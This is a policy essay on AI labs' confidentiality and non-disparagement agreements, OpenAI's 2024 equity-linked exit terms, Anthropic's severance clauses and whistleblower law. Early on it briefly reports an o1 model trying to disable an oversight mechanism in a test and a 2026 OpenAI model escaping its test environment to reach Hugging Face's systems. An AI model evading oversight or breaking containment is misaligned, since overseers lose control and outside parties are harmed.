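# Trust and candour between AI labs and their former staff

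## What insiders know, what binds them, and whom they may tell

A few companies, known in the field as labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs test their own models for danger, write their own safety policies, and mostly decide for themselves what to publish about either. Outsiders who want to know whether a lab is as careful as it claims therefore depend a good deal on its current and former staff. What those people can say depends on their contracts, on employment law, and on whether anyone able to act on it is listening. Legislators and the press first took serious notice in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing equity they had already earned.

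### What outsiders cannot see

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, observed that most public information about developers' practices comes from what developers choose or are required to release. It drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they made public. The average scores, now two years old, were 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures against those risks and 15% for what happened once people were using the models.

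- Unreleased models. A lab's engineers may use a model to write code for months before any customer can try it, and they may never offer it to customers at all.
- Test results. Outsiders can read that OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of runs of one test, because OpenAI printed the figure in the safety document that accompanied the model. A reader of such a document has no way to notice a figure that the lab left out.
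- Incidents. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment in which the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That break-out had a victim outside OpenAI. One that stopped at the lab's own network would not have had one.
- Computing power for safety work. If a lab announces that a fifth of its computing power will go to safety research, only people who can see how it allocates its machines know whether the safety team ever gets them.
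- Departures from published commitments. A lab's safety policy may prescribe a set of steps before each release. The public can read the policy, but not the internal records that would show a skipped step.

Staff see these things at first hand, though each sees only a part. Their expertise matters as well as their access. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the knowledge to identify its risks.

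### What a lab may fairly keep to itself

Some of this secrecy has good reasons, the most familiar of which is commercial. US law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a rival's algorithms by poaching one employee who had access to them. Companies would then have less reason to pay for research.

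The same employee might also take the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A full public account of how a lab guards them, including who has access and how it watches for theft by its own staff, would be of some use to a thief. Yet according to Bommasani and colleagues, outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers follow these practices.

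Some information is also dangerous in itself. A report warning that a model can help someone make a biological weapon comes closer to being a set of instructions if it includes the prompts that worked. LawAI cautions that a law protecting public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce them. Disclosure can also compromise privacy. An honest account of a dispute over a release will usually involve colleagues who never agreed to appear in it, and training data or usage records may identify customers.

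Bommasani and colleagues think these reasons do not justify a blanket rule of silence. Publishing facts that competitors already know does little harm. A lab can describe a risk in general terms without revealing the particular vulnerability, and it can give commercially sensitive material to a government that is able to keep it safe. They think the industry is still so immature that it could disclose a good deal more without any loss to security or competition. They offer no measurement to support that judgement, and sharing material with government depends on the agency's security being good enough. But their argument shifts the question from whether insiders may report a danger to how much detail they may give, and to whom.

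### What the contracts forbid

Four instruments restrain former employees, and people often confuse them. One example is enough to tell them apart. Suppose a former safety tester tells a reporter, "The company released its new model before we had finished testing it, and that was reckless," and the fact that testing was unfinished has never been public.

A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids revealing non-public information, whether or not it reflects badly on the company. It forbids the first half of the tester's sentence, and it would equally forbid her to say that the team had finished a week early and done superb work. Most such agreements make an exception for what is generally known, so they no longer cover the unfinished testing if a newspaper has already reported it.

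A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the critic relies on public facts or offers only an opinion. It forbids the word "reckless" even after the newspaper story has appeared. The praise for the team's early finish would not breach it. None of the reasons for secrecy set out above applies to such a clause, since an opinion about public facts gives away no weights, recipes or trade secrets. A company can still have ordinary business reasons for wanting one, such as protecting its reputation or ending a dispute cleanly.

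An equity condition discourages former staff from speaking by putting their money at risk. Lab employees receive much of their pay as shares or share-like units, and they would normally keep vested equity, which they have already earned, when they leave. If the company can cancel that equity when a leaver refuses to sign a non-disparagement clause, or breaks one, the leaver remains free to speak but loses the money. Shares in a private company have no open market, so their holders generally wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can turn equity into cash. Deciding who may take part in the sale gives a company a milder form of leverage over former staff, even if it never cancels a share.

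By signing an arbitration clause, usually on joining, the tester agrees that any dispute will go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause does not limit what she may say. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of stronger protection, describes these clauses as a way to keep disputes out of view. If the company punishes her for what she said and she contests it, her former colleagues may never hear how the case went.

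Trade secret law also applies, even if the employee has signed nothing. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose one in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover the tester who talks to a reporter. It is doubtful that "we had not finished testing" is a trade secret, though the test methods might well be.

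Courts will sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a real danger. American law gives great weight to freedom of contract, which lets competent adults sign away most rights, but judges do refuse to enforce agreements that violate an important public policy. Nobody can be sure in advance how a court will rule, and LawAI argues that this uncertainty allows even an unenforceable NDA to keep people quiet. This can happen without the company intending it, because a cautious legal department will draft broadly to be safe, and very few new hires turn down a job over the paperwork.

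Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of a penalty keeps people quiet, whether or not anyone would impose it. Theranos was a blood-testing start-up that collapsed after revelations of widespread fraud. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers*, when its employees Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz came forward, the company used their NDAs to threaten them with legal action and financial ruin. Both spoke anyway, but any colleagues who kept quiet because of the same threat would have left no record of it. The silence of former AI lab staff is hard to interpret for the same reason.

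### Four audiences

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. That can be the lab's own managers and board, the government, outside evaluators, or the press and public. The choice greatly affects what can happen next and how much risk the whistleblower runs.

Managers and the board can do the most in the least time. They can postpone a release or order a missing test without secrets leaving the company. But they may also have made the decision being challenged, and the law has not always treated a complaint to such people as whistleblowing. In a 2001 case about a federal employee, an appeals court held that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct was not a "disclosure" and so was not protected. Congress overrode that reading in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*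 (2024).

Insiders who go to the government can go to a regulator or a legislature. A regulator can investigate and, if it has the power, demand documents and impose penalties. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), an audit for Congress, calls tips from workers and the public an important source for agencies that enforce the law, and adds that workers who come forward risk reprisals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, started its whistleblower programme in 2012 and by mid-2025 had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people. Bullock and Arnold cite this figure to show that insiders remain useful even in a heavily regulated industry. The United States has had no regulator of that kind for AI. When LawAI looked in 2025 for an agency suited to receive reports about AI, its best candidate was an export-control bureau in the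 Department of Commerce.

Legislators can do less about any one model, but they can change the rules. *Whistleblowing 101*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, mentions that they can also amplify a message and raise public awareness. But the office's *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* warns that congressional offices have far more work than time and need not take up a case.

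Outside evaluators, such as METR, are organisations independent of the lab that test its models or examine its incidents. An evaluator can rerun a test to see whether the insider was right, which journalists and congressional aides mostly cannot do. But it cannot order anyone to do anything, and it is limited to the access the lab allows. Before relying on an outside evaluation, Bommasani and colleagues would want to know how long and how deeply the evaluator could examine the model, whether the developer paid for the work, and what the evaluator was free to publish. An insider who gives an evaluator confidential material without the lab's consent also takes a legal risk, because the trade secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and attorneys but not to evaluators.

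Most whistleblowers go to the press and the public last, often after other audiences have failed them. Publicity can prompt all the other audiences to act at once. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his NDAs to describe how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising. A series of federal inquiries followed. But publication cannot be undone if the material turns out to be dangerous, and whistleblowers who go public have little legal protection. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to a government agency or within the company. Federal employees have broader protection and may in principle go to any audience, unless a law or an executive order specifically requires the information to be kept secret.

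### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI badly

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids punishing someone for making. Such punishment, whether dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or something subtler, is called retaliation. The United States has no general federal statute that protects private-sector workers from it. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries, often after a scandal. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, enforces more than 20 of these laws, which cover areas including railroads, pipelines, nuclear power, food safety, securities and money laundering, but not AI.

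Technology workers in general are in the same position. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that they have no statute of their own and may have to fit their case under another, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a response to the corporate frauds of the early 2000s. Each of these laws protects only reports about particular kinds of misconduct. A worker who relies on the Occupational Safety and Health Act has only 30 days to file a claim, while federal employees have three years under their own statute.

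State law fills part of the gap. Most of the labs' frontier work happens in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. LawAI considers it a strong statute, and it is for employees who report fraud, but it doesn't protect those who report a danger that no law forbids.

That second situation is the one that worries people in AI, and Bullock and Arnold give an example. A lab trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal test then shows that users can, with a little effort, get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure to compete, the lab adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. A determined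 prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold call the illegality "highly uncertain" before one. An employee who quietly took the results to a government agency might therefore have no remedy if the lab fired her for it.

Their example, if anything, favours the employee, because it includes a false public statement. If the lab released a risky model and said nothing about the tests, it would be even harder to name an offence. Without one, California's general statute would not protect her job, and the federal immunity for trade secrets, which also depends on a suspected violation of law, might not protect her from a suit. The same applies if a lab ignores its own safety policy. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that such conduct can clearly create a risk without breaking any existing law.

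Bullock and Arnold attribute the gap to timing and compare it to the case of Napster, a file-sharing service. When Napster started in 1999, nobody could be sure it was illegal, and the Supreme Court did not settle the legal position of its successors until 2005. An employee who wants to warn about a release due next month needs an answer much sooner than that.

The gap has narrowed. SB 53, a California law written for frontier AI, has been in force since the start of 2026 and, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers. A few states also have general statutes that cover more than breaches of law. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York, but Illinois has one too, which protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger"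 to employees, public health or safety. Elsewhere, a dismissed worker can sue under the common law, since judges often forbid firings that violate a clear public policy. But, again, she and her lawyer can hardly predict whether they will do so in her case.

### How sure, and how dangerous?

Nearly every proposal to close the gap includes two legal tests with a long history under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The act covers most federal civil servants but not employees of private labs.

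Under the reasonable-belief standard, a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong keeps her protection if her belief was reasonable. The test is objective. According to the Congressional Research Service, her belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reasonably have reached the same conclusion from the essential facts that she knew or could readily have found out. She doesn't need definitive proof, and she doesn't have to wait until the violation has happened.

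An engineer might see a failed safety test on Monday and report it on Wednesday, unaware that another team fixed the fault on Tuesday. The standard should protect her if news of the fix was in a restricted folder, but probably not if it was the next entry in the log she was reading. The standard requires more than sincerity, whereas the Illinois wording, "good faith", appears to require little beyond it.

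When no law has been broken, the hazard must be a "substantial and specific danger." The board that hears federal employees' cases considers how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and what its consequences would be. According to an appeals court, likelihood and timing determine whether a danger is specific, and the consequences determine whether it is substantial. Mere disagreement with a policy does not count.

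This would separate lab employees' concerns by how specific they are. "The model we release on Tuesday gives working instructions for a pathogen if you rephrase the question twice" identifies a likely harm, a date and a grave consequence. "The industry is moving too fast and may lose control of what it builds" could well be true, and the consequences would be as substantial as any, but it gives no date or likelihood that an observer could check, and a lab's lawyers would call it a policy disagreement.

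The bill now before Congress borrows the phrase, and Bullock and Arnold accept that it would probably still leave fears of highly speculative future harm unprotected. They say only that this is "for better or worse". It gives employers some protection against staff who would turn every strategic dispute into a legal claim, but it disadvantages people whose main concern about AI is long-term. A researcher with both that concern and a failed test result would be in a much stronger legal position reporting the test.

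## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Whistleblower law matters only once an insider has spoken, but OpenAI's exit paperwork took effect earlier, in the week an employee left, and used the employee's own money as leverage. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) broke the news of its lifelong ban on criticism in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

That week Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had resigned. The two had led the company's research on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike's first public message was just "I resigned". He published his criticisms a few days later, but hardly any other former employees were talking. Piper had seen the exit agreement and thought it explained the silence. On 22 May the news site Vox published her second report, along with some of the documents. In a few places the documents are worded more narrowly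 than the press summaries of them.

### What a leaver received

OpenAI (2024) sent one departing employee, unnamed in the published copy, a short letter and a contract called a General Release. In the letter, OpenAI confirmed the resignation and asked for the laptop and key card back. Among these routine matters, it told the employee that they had to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units.

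The units, OpenAI's version of shares, entitled staff to part of the company's future profits. Staff held them through two holding companies. Under the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), one of the two, a quarter of each grant normally vested after a year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. According to Vox, OpenAI's employees often got most of their expected pay in this form.

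A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. Employers often ask for one at the end of a job and usually pay something extra for it. OpenAI's General Release contained a sweeping promise of this kind. The employee gave up claims for unpaid bonuses, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, including claims she did not yet know she had. She also made several promises about what she would say in future, which she had no reason to expect from the title.

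In paragraph 14, the departing employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The promise had no exception for true statements and no end date, which is why Piper called it lifelong. It also covered OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, investors and lawyers. The safety tester imagined earlier could not have called the model's release reckless, or the manager who ordered it. OpenAI promised nothing similar in return. She might still argue that an offhand remark to a friend was not calculated to harm anybody's reputation, and she kept whatever rights under federal labour law an employee cannot sign away.

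Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parents and children, and made her liable if one of them talked. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. The published wording is slightly less strict, since it covers the terms and the money involved, but the practical difference is small because a former employee who told a reporter "I'm not allowed to criticise OpenAI" would have disclosed a term.

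In paragraph 12, the employee also repeated the confidentiality promise she had made on joining. Its listed examples of confidential information include trade secrets and data, but also staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies". Read literally, the list would cover most of what a safety researcher might want to tell the public.

If she broke any of these promises, OpenAI could claim damages and legal costs and take back anything it had given her under the agreement, expressly including equity. So she could lose the units at the outset if she refused to sign, or years later if she signed and then spoke out. Either way, the dispute would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

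She remained free to file charges with government agencies and give them information, but she waived any money she might receive as a result. That waiver figured in a complaint to the SEC later that year. In exchange for all this, she kept her vested equity, the only benefit listed in Paragraph 1.

### Seven days and sixty

Under the papers, the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days, and the equity lapsed if the holding company did not have a signed release within sixty days.

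An employee who let the first week pass still had 53 days to sign a release and keep her units, but only if OpenAI sent her another copy. She could not write her own, because the Aestas agreement required the release to be in a form acceptable to the company. If she did not sign within the sixty days, her units would be reduced to zero as of the day she left, and she would have to repay any profits she had received on them since then.

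Vox obtained emails that show how OpenAI used the shorter deadline. In the spring of 2024, one departing employee asked for an extra week to review the documents, and a representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that failing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

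Vox confirmed the seven-day limit in two cases, which isn't enough to show that everyone faced it. But the published release looks like a standard form, because two of its paragraphs are intentionally blank and the list of breaches in paragraph 11 includes a non-competition obligation that appears nowhere else in the contract.

Most leavers signed. One who refused and consulted a lawyer received a second set of documents, in which OpenAI made a different threat.

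### Why exclusion from sales costs so much

The new documents contained a warning that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would keep his units but could not sell them in the sales OpenAI organised.

The units had no open market, and holders needed the company's consent for any transfer. OpenAI (2025) has since repeated publicly that it treats transfers without its written consent as void. The rule covers pledges, so holders also need consent to borrow against their equity. In practice, holders could sell only through tender offers. Under the Aestas agreement, the manager of the holding company, itself an OpenAI entity, decided when a tender took place, at what price, how many units people could sell, and who could take part.

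Suppose a former engineer holds units worth $2 million at the price of the last tender. She would lose all of it if OpenAI cancelled the units, whereas if OpenAI only kept her out of tenders, she would still have $2 million on paper but no way to spend it. She would still receive her share of any profits the company paid out, but the agreement opens with a warning that it may never make a profit and may reinvest whatever it earns. The company could also buy her out at fair market value at any time, but she could not force it to. Otherwise, she could only hope that OpenAI would list its shares or change its mind. That chance might be worth a lot to someone rich and patient, but almost nothing to someone who needs the money for a house.

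This threat also suited the company better because, as Vox pointed out, OpenAI could carry it out and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's equity. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded anyone from a sale or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That reply covers people who join a competitor, but not people who refuse to sign. Vox did not name anyone whom OpenAI had shut out of a sale, and could not establish who had authorised the warning.

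### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people.

Kokotajlo described what this put at risk in *simeon_c's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, after simeon_c proposed that donors compensate him. He found the equity hard to value but thought it would probably have been "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He gave no dollar figure, so his remark neither confirms nor contradicts later accounts that put it at roughly $2 million. He added that his family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He had wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he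 would say.

After refusing, he still could not tell everything he knew, because he owed the company the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. He had put most of his family's wealth at risk for the right to criticise the company. In the tester's sentence, that right would cover the word "reckless" but not the fact that the testing was unfinished.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. In the same discussion, simeon_c later credited Piper's reporting with pushing OpenAI to give the units back. OpenAI says it has never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who did not sign. If so, it was not applying its own rules, and departing staff had no way of knowing that. Under the Aestas agreement, units were cancelled automatically if sixty days passed without a release. Kokotajlo wrote of "the equity I gave up", and a colleague reading the same letter would have had good reason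 to think that refusing to sign meant losing all their equity.

### What Altman had signed

OpenAI first replied to Piper after her report was published. A spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

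On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but said OpenAI had never used it. He called this one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running the company. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote, adding that a team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

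The documents of 22 May made both accounts harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president who dealt with personnel, signed the exit letter, which states the condition on vested units in a single plain sentence. The release bears the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman's signature appears three times on the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, once for the manager and twice for the members, for whom an OpenAI entity held power of attorney.

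That agreement gives the company three powers relevant to the dispute. It can cancel units if there is no release within sixty days, control who may join a tender offer, and reduce units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company". The last power covers members whom the company removes for cause, members whose continued membership it judges in good faith to be materially against its interests, and two technical cases involving how someone acquired or holds the units. This is narrower than Vox's description, which said the power applied to any employee whom the company terminated. Still, a company that wanted to use the good-faith ground against a prominent critic would not have to stretch it very far.

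Thirteen months before he apologised, Altman signed an agreement that cancelled the vested equity of leavers who did not sign a release. His signature does not prove that he had read the provision, which is on page 51 of the kind of document that lawyers draft and executives sign without studying every page. Gizmodo therefore went beyond the evidence when it concluded that the leak suggested "Altman did know".

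The published sections of the Aestas agreement require a general release of claims but don't mention non-disparagement. The non-disparagement clause was in the exit documents, which other executives signed. So Altman could have read the 2023 agreement carefully and still not have known that departing staff had to promise not to disparage the company. This does not help his statement much, though, because he was apologising for the provision on cancelling equity, and he had signed a clause that allowed this. The most charitable reading is that he signed without reading, or had forgotten. Vox asked OpenAI whether his statement and his signatures contradicted each other and got no answer.

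### The reversal

OpenAI gave way on 22 and 23 May. In a statement to Vox, it promised never to take away vested equity, removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers, and released former employees from the clauses they had already signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It apologised for not changing the language sooner. In a memo to former employees, which became public on 23 May, OpenAI confirmed that their vested units were safe whether or not they had signed, and promised not to enforce the clauses that barred them from disparaging the company or soliciting its staff.

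This was a large concession, and it came within a week of the first report. But the confidentiality promises stayed in force, so former staff could give opinions and repeat public facts but not reveal what they had seen. OpenAI also did not promise never to exclude someone from a tender offer for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. Vox asked for that commitment in its report and noted that OpenAI had not made it.

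The exception for mutual clauses is easy to defend in contract terms. Where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the leaver, each side had made its promise in exchange for the other's, and releasing only the leaver would have left OpenAI bound with nothing in return. But the standard release was one-sided, so the people with mutual clauses had presumably negotiated their own terms. Senior staff are better placed to do that than junior staff, and they are also likely to know more. OpenAI did not disclose how many mutual agreements there were, and outsiders cannot tell whether a former executive who stays silent has one.

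People also doubted whether everyone else had received the message. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to write to "all" former employees. The commenter argued that if it had left out some prominent safety researchers, headlines about the release would still be true, and those researchers would be unable to correct them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, another forum post from the weeks after the announcement, said that hundreds of former employees had been unable to criticise the company and that few had publicly confirmed their release.

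The "canaries" in the title refer to a practice some companies use because they may be forbidden to mention a secret government demand for customer data. They publish a statement that they have never received such a demand, and remove it if they receive one. Similarly, former employees who are free to speak can say so, and as more of them do, the silence of the rest becomes more informative. The method can only be suggestive, since plenty of people who leave a job have no wish to announce anything.

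Later events show that the release took effect, but not that it covered everyone. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, criticising its restructuring plans. So many people probably wouldn't have done that if they still expected to lose their equity. But twelve is a small fraction of the hundreds of former employees, and people who sign such a brief are the most likely to know whether they are still bound. There is no public count of how many people OpenAI released or left bound.

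### Would the terms have held up?

The validity of these terms remains open to argument, because there is no public ruling on them and OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity. Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law. The one it quotes, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", but an unusual term can still be valid. When the employee with a lawyer challenged the first agreement, OpenAI replaced the threat of cancellation with the threat about tender offers rather than defend it. The company may have doubted its legal position, or it may just have wanted an easier argument.

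The most obvious legal objection is that departing employees received nothing in return for their promises. A contract normally needs an exchange, and under general principles a promise to hand over something already owed does not count as giving anything new. A commenter in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* made this argument in 2024 and, with two caveats, thought the agreement "completely unenforceable", but had not seen the contracts or researched California law.

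The documents strengthen the objection because staff had received their units on the understanding that they would one day sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue. OpenAI then demanded promises of silence as well. But the documents also weaken the objection, because OpenAI could reply that the condition had been there all along and that its right to insist on an acceptable form of release let it decide the contents. A judge or arbitrator would have to decide whether a power to approve the form of a release includes a power to add restrictions on speech. Under contract law, a party with that kind of discretion is generally expected to use it in good faith, which favours the employee.

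Delaware law would have helped OpenAI somewhat, because Aestas is registered there and the state gives great weight to whatever the members of such a company have agreed. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* that a partnership could withhold deferred payments from former partners who had gone to work for competitors, because the partnership agreement allowed it. The comparison is imperfect, since Cantor's partners had agreed to the specific condition under which they forfeited their payments.

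California law governs the General Release and is less favourable to the company. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of the Government Code has barred employers from using a separation agreement to stop someone disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If a non-disparagement clause restricts what a departing employee may disclose about workplace conditions, the agreement must include, in substance, a prescribed sentence preserving the right to disclose unlawful acts. The published release has no such sentence, though it has an exception for sexual harassment and abuse and general reservations of rights that cannot be waived. A former employee who wanted to report illegal conduct at OpenAI would therefore have had a good argument that the non-disparagement clause could not stop her, but the statute would have helped her much less if she wanted to warn of a danger that broke no law.

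The same section requires employers to give leavers at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI may have chosen its seven-day deadline, which Vox's sources found harsh, to meet that legal minimum, since seven calendar days normally contain exactly five business days. Seven days would have been too short for employees aged 40 or over, because the published release includes claims of age discrimination, and federal law requires that they have at least 21 days to consider giving up those claims. OpenAI may have sent older leavers a different version, but even if it didn't, only the waiver of age claims would be invalid.

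Federal labour law offered a broader argument against such agreements, but that argument has since weakened. In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case about workers furloughed by a Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with sweeping confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had read the decision broadly, and President Trump's appointees have since taken control of the board. A departing employee could hardly rely on the ruling now. It also never protected supervisors, and the rights behind it concern pay and working conditions more than product safety.

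OpenAI would probably have struggled to take someone's vested equity over a true report of illegal conduct. It would have had a stronger case against a former employee who had signed and then simply called the company reckless. An employee with a week to decide could not have counted on either outcome. To find out, she would have had to go to arbitration, risking most of her savings and possibly liability for OpenAI's legal fees.

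One participant in simeon_c's discussion suggested that donors might do more good by paying for a lawsuit than by compensating people who refused to sign. The participant argued that a precedent against taking vested equity from people who refused to sign might make other former employees much more comfortable speaking out. When OpenAI backed down, the most obvious reason to bring such a suit disappeared, and the law remained unsettled for people who had signed similar terms at other labs.

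## Non-disparagement clauses at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's threat to vested equity was unusual, but many companies ask departing staff to promise not to criticise them. Anthropic gave departing staff severance pay in exchange for that promise. Google DeepMind included it in the employment contracts of some of its British staff. Neither company is publicly known to have enforced such a clause, but Meta has enforced one against the author of a memoir.

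### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024, a few weeks after OpenAI backed down over its non-disparagement agreements, a LessWrong user claimed to know from private information that Anthropic had used them too. According to the post, the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to disparage it or reveal the promise.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion that the company had never tied a non-disparagement clause to vested equity. However, he wrote, it had included such clauses "by default" in its severance agreements, and some employment contracts outside the United States had also contained them. Anthropic had since decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had started removing the clauses on 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal. It had not announced the change, and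 one participant complained that it should have spoken up when the OpenAI story broke.

McCandlish promised people who had already signed that they could now say so publicly, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised concerns about safety at the company. He did not mention other kinds of criticism, so a former employee who thought Anthropic's lobbying was dishonest could not tell from his statement whether she was free to say it.

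Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, then confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a secret clause of this kind. He had no equity to lose and received a cash payment. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him, though Nanda did not contest the clause itself. He wrote that in hindsight he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning the agreement down.

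He also published the wording. Each side promised not to make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so the clause covered true criticism too. It made exceptions for protected disclosures under British law and for reports of crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities. A separate clause required both sides to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential.

That last phrase bears on a dispute about McCandlish's candour. He had expressed regret that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause, and the LessWrong member who had made the accusation called this a lie. The critic was right that Nanda's agreement, at least, was clear on this point, because it required him to conceal its existence and so barred him from mentioning the clause. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement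 agreement, and repeated that everyone was now free to discuss having signed one. He may not have known about agreements like Nanda's when he first replied.

When Nanda asked to be released from his agreement, Anthropic freed him from both the non-disparagement and the secrecy clauses, and did not limit the release to safety. It also treated mutual clauses differently from OpenAI, which had left them in force. McCandlish said that Anthropic would keep honouring its own side of mutual agreements, and the company had released Nanda from his.

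Nanda had been kept from criticising Anthropic for two years, but his opinion of it was fairly mild. He was broadly a fan of the company, had recommended its safety jobs to friends, and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that it was too willing to advance AI capabilities and worsen the race between labs, and that it owed the public a clearer account of its reasons. Other former employees' views may be harsher. Someone on good terms with Anthropic can easily ask its personnel department for a release, but someone with a serious grievance would alert the company by asking, before she had made any criticism. Nanda encouraged others to ask but could not guarantee that they would get the same answer.

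Anthropic did not say how many people had signed. Someone who left in mid-2023 said they had never received such an offer, and another participant pointed out that severance agreements usually go to people a company dismisses or lays off.

The company also had defenders. One start-up founder said that an investor and a law firm had each given him a severance letter template with non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. He thought there were sensible reasons for them. When a dismissed employee tells her side, the company often can't tell its own without exposing colleagues or inviting a lawsuit. And if the terms of one settlement get out, the next person to leave will demand the same. This is a fair defence of keeping the sum secret, but a much weaker one of hiding the promise not to criticise, because readers who don't know about the promise will assume that a former employee who says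 nothing is content.

### The dispute at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, the dispute over staff contracts grew out of opposition to military work. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models in classified settings. About 600 employees signed a petition against classified military work that month, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, and several researchers later resigned.

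Two of them were Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London. Liguori's last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day the BBC carried an interview in which she said that Google's growing military work made her ashamed to work there. She added, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

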